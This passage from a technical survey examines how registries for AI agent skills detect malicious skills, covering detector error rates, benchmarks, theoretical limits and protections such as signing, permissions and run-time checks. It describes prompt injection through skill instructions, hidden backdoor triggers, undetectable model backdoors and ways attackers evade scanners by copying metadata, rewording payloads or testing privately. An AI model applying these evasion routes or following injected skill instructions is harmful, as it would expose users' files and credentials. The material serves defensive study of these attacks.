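Detectors also mistook firm instructions for prompt injection, and this error accounted for 10% of the findings. One skill's instructions had the agent start the next phase of a task without asking the user again, and a detector flagged this as an attempt to bypass permission requests. Installation commands caused 9% of the findings. In another 6%, the detector could not inspect the whole package and treated that as a sign of malice.

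Most of these errors came from not checking whether the skill needed the flagged operation for its advertised job.

### Why malicious skills get through

When detectors that use only rules missed an attack, they had usually failed to recognise it. In 59% of the misses, no rule matched the harmful behaviour, and in another 25%, the attack was an instruction in ordinary prose. In the other 16%, the detector reported the behaviour but did not rate it as serious enough to block the skill.

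Detectors that use a language model most often failed by identifying the malicious content and then letting the skill through. This accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector. Skill Vetter did this in 151 cases, and in 92 of them it dismissed the threat because the folder contained no code to carry out the instructions. That reasoning is wrong for skills, as ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites showed.

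Skill Vetter also passed a script that changed where the computer would get software packages, on the grounds that the change did no direct harm. Payloads of this kind had worked best in the experiments by Qu and colleagues.

Stricter severity ratings would not solve the problem. The detector skillscan-security flagged undeclared network access in 48.3% of malicious skills but also in 29.3% of benign ones, so blocking skills for that finding alone would block many more benign skills.

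### Better instructions for the detector

Yang and colleagues used these results to write two additions to Skill Vetter's instructions. One told the agent not to dismiss an attack it had identified merely because the folder contained no code, the harm would come later, or the user could remove the harmful part. The other told it to look for evidence of an actual attack instead of imagining how someone might misuse the skill.

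They tested the additions on skills not used in the error analysis. F1 improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, by up to 22.7 percentage points. On new skills from *MalSkillBench*, GPT-5.4's average number of false alarms on 150 benign skills fell from 66 to 9, and its misses among 150 malicious skills fell from 11 to 6.

In the same test, the 7.0% miss rate carried over poorly to unfamiliar attacks. One of the three datasets was SkillSafetyBench, which the researchers had not used before. The original Skill Vetter with Qwen3.6, which did best in the main test, missed an average of 109 of its 154 malicious skills, or 71%. The new instructions raised that to 114 but cut GPT-5.4's misses from 52 to 32, about a fifth of the attacks. One possible reason for the high miss rates is that SkillSafetyBench was designed to measure how agents respond to unsafe skills, so its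 attacks may look less like the malware that detectors are built to catch.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested detectors on skills from sources excluded from the training data. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. Skill Scanner and SkillSpector, both run without a language model, flagged at most about 1% of benign skills, but Skill Scanner caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones and SkillSpector caught none.

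### Malicious skills confirmed by running them

To check its labels, *MalSkillBench* runs the malicious skills that its own program generates. An agent uses each skill in an isolated container, and a monitor records file access, network connections and new processes. The skill enters the benchmark if the record contains an expected sign of the attack, such as a connection to a particular server, or if a language model judges with at least 70% confidence that the attack occurred.

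Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate ranged from 75.8% for attacks that relied on prompt injection to 94.5% for attacks in code. The benchmark also includes 703 malicious skills from public registries, many of them duplicates, and 27 from the test suites of existing detectors. Its 4,000 benign skills are among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

The verification is weaker for prompt injection than for code. An agent may follow a malicious instruction without leaving a trace in the system's records, so these cases depend on the language model's judgement. The benchmark also accepts cases where the agent recognised the injection and refused. In those cases, the skill contains malicious text, but the run does not show that the attack works.

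*MalSkillBench* compared 12 detector configurations. Sentry's Skill Scanner (a different program from Cisco's) had the highest F1, missing 1.6% of malicious skills and flagging 23.4% of benign ones. It caught 97.6% of prompt injections, so the results do not support the abstract's statement that the strongest detector "collapses" on these attacks. Other detectors were weaker against prompt injection. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of prompt injections, and only 35.8% of attacks that put biased or false content into the agent's answers.

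The choice of malicious skills could even reverse the detectors' ranking. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the full set but 87.9% of the skills from public registries. Most of the registry skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. A registry that tested detectors only against past attacks would therefore overrate VirusTotal as a defence against new ones.

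*MalSkillBench* also tried to build a better detector by pairing existing scanners for ordinary software packages with existing programs that detect prompt injection. Flagging a skill when either tool raised an alarm caught nearly all attacks, but the pairs with the highest recall also flagged most benign skills. Requiring both tools to agree could eliminate false alarms, but then the pair caught at most about 5% of attacks. Neither type of tool checks whether a skill's code and instructions fit its advertised purpose.

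### Small models on the user's own computer

A company may not want to send private skills to an outside service for checking. *SKILLLITE* therefore tests detection with language models small enough to run locally. Fixed programs first collect sensitive operations from the skill's files. A small model then reads SKILL.md to infer the skill's purpose and the abilities it should need. The model then judges whether that purpose justifies the operations.

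With a small version of Google's Gemma 4, this method missed 13.2% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* and flagged 5.1% of the benign ones. On skills from public registries, it missed 26.3% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.8% of the benign ones. The malicious skills in the second test were the 157 from Liu, Chen and colleagues. The labels on those skills are disputed, so some of the roughly 41 misses may have been correct.

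*SKILLLITE* had the best F1 in these comparisons, but the other detectors mostly ran on the same small model, which put those designed for larger models at a disadvantage. Skill Vetter, for instance, flagged 51.1% of the benign skills in *MalSkillBench* when it used Gemma.

In an ablation on a third benchmark, removing the step that infers a skill's purpose raised the method's miss rate from 3.9% to 70.8%. However, the attacker writes the text from which the model infers that purpose. According to the paper, the registry skills that the method still missed were mainly those whose sensitive operations seemed to fit their stated purpose.

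### The same detector in four tests

Cisco's Skill Scanner appears in enough studies to show how far published error rates can differ. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The following figures are all for versions that use a language model:

| Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 7.3% | 36.6% |
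| *SKILLLITE*, on the *MalSkillBench* skills | 9.3% | 46.0% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 15% | 67% |

The miss rate varies by about 10 percentage points across the tests, and the false-alarm rate by nearly 50. The tests used different language models, and most also used different benign skills, so the table cannot show which difference had more effect on the rates. The spread in false-alarm rates does show that a rate measured on one benchmark poorly predicts the rate on another collection of skills.

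### What a flag means when malicious skills are rare

How likely a flagged skill is to be malicious also depends on how common malicious skills are. If π is the malicious share of the registry, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

In the test by Yang and colleagues, 60% of the skills were malicious, and 95.7% of the flags from Skill Vetter with Qwen3.6 were correct. The survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If the same detector had the same error rates on that collection, the result would be:

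| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 157 malicious skills | 146 | 11 |
| 98,223 other skills | 6,188 | 92,035 |

About 2.3% of the 6,334 flags would be correct. With Skill Scanner's error rates, 0.8% would be. Skill Vetter's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.15% for half of its flags to be correct.

The 157 skills are only the confirmed malicious ones in the collection, so some apparent false alarms might be real attacks. Flags would be correct considerably more often if a larger share of skills were malicious. At 1.9%, the share that Snyk confirmed in its February sample, about 22% of flags would be correct.

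Even at 2.3% precision, the detector could be useful to a registry with enough reviewers, who would read 6,334 skills instead of 98,380 and still find 146 of the 157 attacks. Automatically removing every flagged skill would be much harder to justify, since it would delete about 42 other skills for each confirmed attack.

### Warnings on ClawHub

SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it examined, which suggests that false alarms are even more common in practice. If 11.9% of the registry were malicious, as in Koi's first audit, and SkillSpector caught every malicious skill, it would still have flagged about 38% of the benign ones, compared with 7% to 22% in the test by Yang and colleagues. The rate may be higher because ClawHub runs the detector with a different model or settings, or because its skills are harder to judge than those in the benchmarks.

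As on Skills.sh, the scanners on ClawHub rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a rule-based scanner, and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one of the three. Agreement among the scanners was only slightly better than chance.

*After the Party* (2026), a study of 65,175 ClawHub listings, found that the language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills as suspicious and one as malicious. ClawHub blocks skills rated malicious but leaves suspicious ones available with a warning. Saha and colleagues tested a local replica of ClawHub's checks and found that it always flagged plainly malicious text, though in about a third of cases only as suspicious. Reworded or repositioned malicious text often escaped blocking in the replica.

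## Theoretical limits of inspecting metadata and skills

Better models and instructions can lower a detector's error rates but cannot eliminate all errors. A detector has to give the same result for two skills that are identical in everything it reads, even if one is benign and the other malicious. Other limits come from the theory of computation, probability and cryptography. Most of these are narrower than they first appear, and a registry can often avoid them if it is willing to reject benign skills more often.

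### Exact copies of honest metadata

An attacker can copy the name and description of a legitimate spreadsheet skill word for word and put a payload in the copy's script. A detector that reads only metadata receives the same text for both skills, so it can't flag the copy without also flagging the original.

Let D(m) be the probability that the detector flags a skill with metadata m. If an attacker copies k honest skills with metadata m₁ to mₖ, then

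share of copies caught = (1/k) Σ D(mᵢ) = share of copied originals flagged.

A detector that flags 6 of 100 original skills will also flag 6 of their 100 copies, which is no better than flagging 6% of skills at random. More training data or a larger model would not help. The attacker can also copy only skills that the registry lists without a warning. If the detector always gives the same result for the same text, it will then catch none of the copies.

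Attackers who write their own metadata give the detector more to work with. If P is the distribution of honest metadata and Q the distribution of malicious metadata, every metadata-only detector obeys

catch rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance, which *BiasBusters* used to measure shifts in models' choices. At a distance of 0.2, a detector that flagged 5% of honest skills could catch at most 25% of malicious ones. The attacker controls Q, and copying honest metadata at random reduces the distance to zero.

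The same argument applies to anything else a detector does not read. The detector in *SkillScreen* (2026) reads a skill's Markdown text but not its bundled code, so an attacker could copy a benign skill's SKILL.md in full and change only a script. *SkillScreen* states that detecting behaviour found only in the code requires analysing the whole package.

A registry can easily find exact copies by comparing each new upload with its existing listings. However, a match does not show which of the two skills is malicious, and honest developers also republish each other's work. To tell the two apart, the registry would need to know who published first and under what identity, and this provenance cannot be established from the copied text.

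Exact copying also makes an attacker's skill less likely to be chosen than optimised metadata would. A word-for-word copy listed beside its original would probably be chosen no more than half the time, compared with about 74% for the metadata that Wen and colleagues optimised, and it would start with fewer downloads. A metadata check that catches boasts, misspelt names and orders to the agent is therefore still useful, because it makes attackers give up wording that would have gained them users.

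### Slanted descriptions of harmless skills

In the reverse case, the description is slanted but the instructions and scripts are harmless, so a detector that inspects them finds no payload. The skill then counts as malicious only if its description is judged deceptive rather than merely persuasive.

A reviewer can check some claims in a skill's description against its contents, such as "reads Excel files" against the scripts and "actively maintained" against the version history. Checking "the best spreadsheet skill" would require testing the skill against every rival. "Always choose this skill" is an order, so it is neither true nor false. A description can also mislead without containing a false statement, for example by listing the five file formats a skill handles but not mentioning that it fails on large files, and honest authors leave out weaknesses too.

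A registry could judge a skill's description by whether every statement in it is true. The metadata that Wen and colleagues optimised was meant to meet this standard, yet it still drew agents away from other skills. The registry could also judge whether the description leads agents to choose a worse tool than they otherwise would. This second standard is closer to what users care about, but the registry cannot apply it by reading a single skill. It would have to run the competing skills on the same tasks and compare the results.

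A registry could avoid the problem by requiring descriptions to state what a skill does and when to use it, and by banning superlatives and orders addressed to the agent. A detector could enforce most of this without judging anyone's motives, and honest authors could easily comply. These rules would exclude the two kinds of sentence that worked best for Saha and colleagues. They would still allow a skill to be chosen because its description is thorough, but this does little immediate damage if the skill is harmless. The greater danger is that its publisher gathers users and then releases a harmful version.

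### Rice's theorem and the option to refuse

A detector that reads the whole folder has access to any bundled payload, but it may still be unable to work out what a script will do. Rice's theorem, proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Whether a script will ever send a password to someone is a behavioural property, unlike whether its text contains the word "password", which is easy to check.

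No program can always tell whether a skill is harmful. A skill can include a script that runs any chosen calculation and, if it finishes, uploads the user's passwords. The script is harmful exactly when the calculation ends, so a detector that was always right about such scripts could tell, for any calculation, whether it ends. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

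*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The conjecture has no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any practical test would end before the program performed the forbidden action.

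The paper also shows that it is harder to confirm that a program is safe than that it is unsafe. Running an unsafe program for long enough will eventually reveal the forbidden action, but no finite run can establish that a program will never perform it. A rule that a script's published output must not depend on a secret is even harder to check. Two runs with different secrets may produce the same output so far and differ later. If one run stops producing output, an observer cannot tell whether it has finished or is only slow. There is therefore no general method for confirming that a script follows the rule, or for confirming every violation.

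Rice's theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but a detector can still be right about nearly all the scripts people write. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe, leaving out those whose status he could not establish. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on their length, but 128 steps missed none. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker. This is reassuring about honest mistakes but not about attackers, who can write such programs.

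A checker can also reject whatever it cannot verify. Linux does this with eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the operating system's kernel, and admits only those that its verifier can prove safe. A checker with this policy would reject the Goldbach script, which is reasonable because a spreadsheet skill does not need to search for counterexamples in number theory.

A strict checker can reject the work of honest authors whose programs are safe but hard to verify. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never admits an unsafe program must also exclude some safe program of about the checker's own length. In his enumeration of very small program models, the simplest rule, which admits only models with no forbidden action anywhere, accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated checker would accept more.

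Another option is to limit how long a script may run. If the limit is one minute, a sandbox can determine whether the script does harm on a given input by running it for that minute. Pérez-Acle shows that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. A minute per test is practical for a registry, but the registry would have to repeat the test for every input it wanted to cover.

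Skills are harder to verify than kernel extensions because an agent can follow the prose in SKILL.md by writing and running new programs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) nevertheless applies the conservative approach to them with a checker called SkillFortify. Bhardwaj proves that, within the paper's model of how skills behave, a skill that passes the checker cannot use resources it does not declare. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms but missed 20 malicious skills, for an F1 score of 96.15%.

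The proof allows for such misses because it limits what a skill can access but doesn't address the skill's purpose. A skill that declares that it reads files and uses the network can still use both to steal a file. The approach also depends on skill authors making declarations. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any pre-approved tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the folder's contents could do. A registry could require full declarations for publication, which would give a checker like SkillFortify more to enforce.

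### The odds of finding a trigger by testing

A registry can also run a skill many times and watch for harm. If each test has an independent probability p of containing the trigger, and the payload always runs when it does, the probability that n tests reveal the backdoor is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of the trigger in one test | Found in 100 tests | Found in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
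|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | about 3 million |

Running 10,000 tests without incident rules out, at 95% confidence, only triggers that appear more often than about 3 times in 10,000. The users of a popular skill may run it far more often than any tester. If 100,000 people each made ten requests a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would appear about once a day. A long secret phrase would almost never appear by chance in testing or use, so the attacker would have to deliver it.

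These odds assume that testers choose inputs at random, which a good tester would not do. If a script checks for a certain date, for example, a reviewer can read the condition and set the clock to that date. Reviewers cannot do this when the condition is hidden in a bundled model, as in BadSkill.

Triggers that rely on a language model's judgement may also be easier to find because they are imprecise. At ElasticBack's misfire rate of about 14% on unfamiliar tasks, ten varied tests would expose the backdoor 78% of the time if misfires were independent. Some skills probably misfire more than others, so the real figure could be lower.

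Sandbox runs also miss behaviour that has no trigger. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills in their survey could run system commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox, usually in a single session. One family of skills included a setup script that can make lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but the script never ran in the sandbox because none of the skill's other files referred to it.

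### Model backdoors that no efficient test can detect

For some backdoors in machine-learning models, there is a proof that neither testing nor reading will find them in any reasonable time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a small change to any application x, producing x′, so that the model reverses its decision:

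h(x′) = −h(x),

where h is the backdoored model and its two possible answers are 1 and −1.

The paper's first construction works with any classifier. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who examines the model itself may find the signature check, but still could not work out an input that activates it.

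The second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors who have the model's weights and all the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that sets the first layer of a small network to random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The attacker runs the normal training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing that distribution from the normal one is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The paper gives a similar result for another simple network, based on a different hardness assumption.

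The paper describes the second construction as a proof of concept. Both networks have a single hidden layer, whereas practical models usually have many layers, all of which change during training. This backdoor's key is a fixed change that the attacker adds to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can activate the backdoor on others.

The theorems apply to few skills, because most skills contain no model, and the attacker does not train the language model that runs the agent. A registry can also refuse bundled models or accept them only from known sources, since the theorems limit only detection. For skills that need a bundled model, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that do not require finding the backdoor. The defender can supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. The defender can also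 add random noise to the model's inputs, which can disrupt the attacker's small changes to them, but only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. Further training is less dependable, because the signature backdoor can survive any amount of it.

Simpler backdoors are more vulnerable to detection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same training to get a model that also recognises it. If recognising the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

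Kaneko tested this on four language models. Qwen2.5-7B and the defender's copy both learned to recognise the trigger with 91% accuracy when it depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. When it depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

This does not contradict the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers alter the model directly or tamper with its random numbers. A skill's publisher controls the whole model and could do either. BadSkill's model learned its trigger from labelled requests, so a defender could probably reconstruct the trigger, but only after collecting examples of it, which a reviewer of a new skill would not have.

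### The gap between review and use

A detector's verdict applies to the files it examined at the time of the review. The skill's later behavior also depends on anything it downloads, the other skills on the machine and the language model that reads its instructions. A correct verdict can therefore become wrong. In AIR's demonstration, only the web page behind the skill's link changed.

Dependencies, the outside packages that a skill's code relies on, create the same gap less visibly. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of 6,309 skills declared dependencies, and 99% of those had at least one without a fixed version. An ordinary update to such a package changes what the skill runs. In 75 skills, a dependency came from a web host that someone else might be able to take over.

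Cryptographic hashes partly protect against files that change after review. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The user's software can refuse to run any file whose hash differs from that of the reviewed version. A registry could also require fixed versions for all dependencies. Neither measure works for content that is supposed to change, such as a weather forecast or current documentation. Banning all downloads would exclude many useful skills, and allowing skills to download only data would not solve the problem because a language model may treat the data as instructions. Repeated scans shorten the period in which a changed page can do harm, but a server can show a scanner one page and users another.

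Checking combinations of skills across a whole registry quickly becomes expensive. A registry with 50,000 skills has about 1.25 billion possible pairs. At $0.0012 per check, the lowest price in the tests by Yang and colleagues, checking every pair once would cost about $1.5 million, and checking every set of three would cost about $25 billion. It makes more sense to check only the set installed on a particular machine each time the user adds a skill. That is affordable, but it requires a detector that can recognise harmful combinations, and most detectors tested on SkillCascade could not.

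### Intent that the files do not show

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill, much like the one Schmotz and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, whose backup script uploads each edited file to an outside server. The instruction to run the script looks like a routine precaution, and the script alone looks like an ordinary upload.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector that analyses a skill's instructions and code together. Across five language models, it caught an average of 95.2% of malicious skills. Its average accuracy was 85.6% on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills, which implies that it also flagged about 24% of the benign ones.

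Connecting the instruction to the upload still does not reveal who runs the server or why. The same files could come from a company that offers backups, a thief, or a researcher demonstrating an attack, so a detector that reads only the files has to classify all three the same way, as with copied metadata. In this case, the server's address contains the name SkillJect, so the sample probably came from research.

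Destructive commands are just as ambiguous, since a skill that cleans up a disk has to delete files. Chen and Ji (2026) report in *SkillsMetric* that their detector, which analyses skills without running them, caught 93% of data-theft attacks but none of the attacks that damaged a computer with common system commands. Security tools are ambiguous in the same way. In the survey by Pandey and colleagues, openly offensive security tools made up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat.

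A registry can check whether a skill discloses what it does instead of trying to judge its intent. For example, it could require a backup skill to name the server in its description and have the agent ask the user before the first upload. An honest backup company loses little by complying. A thief has to disclose where the files go or lie about it, and comparing the description with the script could expose the lie. The requirement doesn't stop a thief who discloses everything and relies on users not to read it.

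### What imperfect checks cost an attacker

A detector can make attacks less worthwhile even if it misses some. If it misses 7% of malicious skills and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs about 14 uploads on average to get one through. If the registry bans an account after each detection, the attacker also needs about 14 accounts. ClawHub requires each account to be linked to a GitHub account at least a week old.

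Attackers can evade a detector more easily if they can run it themselves. Several of the scanners are public, so an attacker can rewrite a skill in private until it passes and upload it only once. Most published miss rates don't account for this. *MaliciousSkillBench*, for example, states that its scanner comparison is not a test of deliberate evasion. A registry can make private testing harder by keeping some checks secret or changing them often, although secrecy also makes it harder for honest authors to learn why a skill was rejected.

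Evasion usually has drawbacks for the attacker as well. An exact copy can't use better wording than the original, and a rare trigger reaches fewer victims. Changing a linked page after the review requires a server, whose address investigators can trace and block. These drawbacks matter most to attackers who depend on volume. Two accounts published 90% of the malicious skills that Antiy counted in ClawHavoc, many from the same templates, so even a crude check for near-duplicates would have made much more work for them. The drawbacks matter less to an attacker who wants one particular victim and can spend weeks on a single skill.

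None of these studies measured what attackers spend, so the size of the deterrent is unknown. For some checks it is probably very small, as the padded file in the omnicogg skill suggests.

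## Tests of protections that do not depend on inspection

Some protections work without anyone judging whether a skill is malicious. Signatures and fixed versions reveal copying and later changes, permissions limit what a skill can reach, and run-time checks block individual actions. None of these changes which skill an agent chooses. One run-time check stopped every attack in a small test, but the test covered only data leaving the machine. A permission system cut attack success rates by 40% to 50%. The best measurements of signing come from ordinary software packages, not skills.

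### Signed publishers

A publisher signs a skill by using a secret key to compute a signature from the skill's hash. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone else has altered the files. This protects against some impersonation, because an attacker who took over a developer's old GitHub name, for example, could not sign new files with the developer's key.

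A signature does not show that the signer is honest. The accounts behind ClawHavoc could have signed all their skills with valid signatures. Signing does not protect against a slanted description, a malicious instruction or a hidden trigger that the publisher added.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) therefore adds a list of trusted signers, each with a maximum clearance level. The agent's software checks every skill at startup, before it reads any outside input, and rejects a skill if its signer is not on the list or any other check fails. It then loads no more skills until the next restart. The list blocks skills from unknown signers, which a signature alone cannot do, but it also blocks honest newcomers until someone vouches for them, which would be a serious drawback on a registry meant to be open to everyone.

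*InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for connecting agents, puts a statement of what a skill enables into a signed credential, and the agent's software verifies the distributor's signature at installation. The paper concludes that an agent cannot advertise a capability it does not have. But the signature proves only who made the statement, and a distributor can sign a false one.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) sketches a way to check some of these claims. The publisher would ship a skill with an analysis of its scripts and machine-readable proofs, and the user's software would recheck them without trusting the publisher.

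A signing requirement might exclude many skills, judging by npm, the JavaScript registry, where publishers can attach a signed record of a package's origin. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found such records on 51.4% of popular packages but only 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, so npm would shut out most of its packages if it suddenly required them. Some publishers also stop providing them. Of 188 packages that had once offered signed evidence with a stable release, 19 later published a stable release without it.

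Software can also record who usually publishes a package and warn the user when that changes. In one set of 321 such alerts, 274 were about a publisher or signing key that was new to the package. An account thief would cause the same alert as a new maintainer, so somebody has to investigate each alert.

### Fixed versions and recognisable copies

A lockfile records the exact version and hash of everything an agent has installed. Someone who had locked the imitation Paperclip skills before 11 July would have kept the clean files when the attacker changed them. But users also miss security fixes until they accept a new version. A lockfile wouldn't have stopped AIR's demonstration, in which only the linked page changed.

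Bhardwaj's checker, SkillFortify, can write lockfiles for skills. He ran it twice on each of ten configurations, and the two files matched every time, so the lockfiles are reproducible. This matters because random differences would hide real changes. The test did not include a tampered skill, and Bhardwaj left signing for a later version.

SkillFortify also computes a trust score that falls when a skill goes without updates. At the default setting, a score of 0.85 drops to 0.35 after 90 days. In a simulation, skills with weekly updates stayed above 0.70. A malicious publisher can release weekly updates too, and Bhardwaj did not test whether the score predicts which skills are safe.

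Hashes cannot show that two skills are nearly the same. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes giving each component of a skill a fingerprint that stays similar when the component is reworded or renamed. Comparing fingerprints could show that two skills have the same code but different stated purposes. This might help a registry find the reworded copies that MetaCascade produces, but the scoring method still needs validation on new skills. The paper also points out that recognising an altered copy does not establish whether it is safe.

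### Profiling what a skill can reach

Users need to know what a skill can do before they can limit it sensibly. Pandey and colleagues had language models read every file in 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com and infer each skill's capabilities. Half could run system commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could use the network and 13% could reach credentials.

Most skills with sensitive capabilities were not flagged as suspicious or malicious. The scanner flagged 5.4% of all skills, but 70% had at least one sensitive capability. Of the 1,621 skills with the greatest exposure, 1,306 were rated benign. A review that checks only for malice would pass all 1,306, although a mistake or a later change in one of them could do a lot of damage.

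Some combinations of capabilities deserve extra attention. The researchers found 397 skills that could both reach credentials and use the network. They also found 628 that could read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out, a combination that makes theft possible. That is a tenth of the sample, few enough to review by hand.

A profile can also expose part of a backdoor. If a script contains an upload function that runs only on a certain date, someone reading the code can still list network access in the profile without knowing the date. An encrypted payload like SkillTrojan's would be harder to profile.

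The researchers' own company, Metano Labs, built and operates the scanner that these figures depend on, and nobody has checked it against independent data. In 89 repeat scans, it gave the same verdict 84% of the time. The sample also leaves out the most and least popular skills, so the percentages do not describe either registry as a whole.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that a registry or an independent assessor could publish a signed profile for each version of a skill. They have not built or tested such a system, and they note that users tend to stop paying attention to repeated warnings.

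### Permissions for each skill

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that restrains skills, whereas a profile only informs users. Each skill has a manifest, a file that lists what the skill may do, such as read files in the current workspace or post data to the web. Before the agent carries out any tool call, SkillGuard compares the call with the manifest and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Because one command can do almost anything, a small agent first reads the command and any scripts it calls to work out which permissions they need.

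In one example, a skill for editing Word documents contains the same kind of backup script as the 2025 PowerPoint demonstration. SkillGuard finds that the script posts data to the web, which the manifest does not list, and blocks it.

Pan and colleagues ran 50 contextual and 50 obvious attacks from *Skill-Inject* on each of three agents. The table gives results without and with SkillGuard. The last column shows how often agents completed the user's task during the contextual attacks:

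| Agent and model | Contextual attacks | Obvious attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

Codex gained the most protection proportionally but also accounted for the entire drop in completed tasks, probably because some manifests omitted permissions it needed. SkillGuard increased token use by about 25% on average. Codex took almost twice as long, while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop after a refusal.

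These results are hard to apply to a malicious publisher because two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand, using the clean version of each skill. The test therefore resembles an attack on an honest skill whose permissions have already been set. A malicious publisher would also write the manifest and could request web access in it. On the other hand, the researchers automatically approved every permission that a manifest declared, and a careful user might have refused some.

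SkillGuard did not stop attacks that needed no extra permission. An email skill must be allowed to send email, so SkillGuard could not stop an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. It also could not stop a document editor from replacing politically sensitive words, because the skill needs permission to edit. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network access to named addresses, which would help with some of these cases but not with the altered document.

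Permissions should also work against hidden triggers, because the check happens when the payload acts, regardless of what triggered it. Permissions would not help with a backdoor that only falsifies the skill's results. The researchers did not test SkillGuard on any of the backdoors from the laboratory studies.

Bhardwaj designed run-time limits for SkillFortify but did not implement them. Of the 20 malicious skills SkillFortify missed, 12 relied on misleading names, which nobody can recognise without a list of genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues add that SkillFortify's fixed rules cannot connect an instruction in SKILL.md with the script it calls. SkillFortify raised no false alarms, but a program had generated the benign test skills to contain nothing suspicious. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills, which often run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

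*SkillScope* (2026) instead rewrites a skill's instructions or scripts so that the skill does only what its task requires. The 95 skills chosen for repair had carried out 279 unnecessary actions in testing, about three each. A malicious publisher could restore such actions in the next version.

### Isolation and credentials

Isolation limits the whole agent instead of one skill. An agent in a container without network access cannot upload a stolen file, whether the instruction came from SKILL.md, a script or a hidden trigger. But it also cannot use skills that need the network, such as those that send email or look up the weather. A container protects only what is outside it, so a skill can still damage the files the user puts inside.

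A sandbox must also resist attempts to escape it. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) cites a study by Shan and colleagues in which OpenClaw, without added defences, resisted only 17% of escape attempts. It also cites a survey that found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills, with 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately usable. Giving an agent a temporary key for one service would limit the damage from such leaks, including accidental ones, though it would not prevent misuse of that service.

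### Checking each message against the task

A permission covers a type of action, such as sending data to the web. It does not settle whether a particular file should go to a particular address. RuntimeTickets, the system that Gao and colleagues built, makes this decision for each outgoing message. It relies on three trusted elements that the host, meaning whoever runs the agent, sets up before the skill runs:

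- The task goal includes a delivery contract, which names the recipient, a test that the delivered file must pass and the maximum amount to send.
- The host grant lists every destination that any task may use and sets an overall limit.
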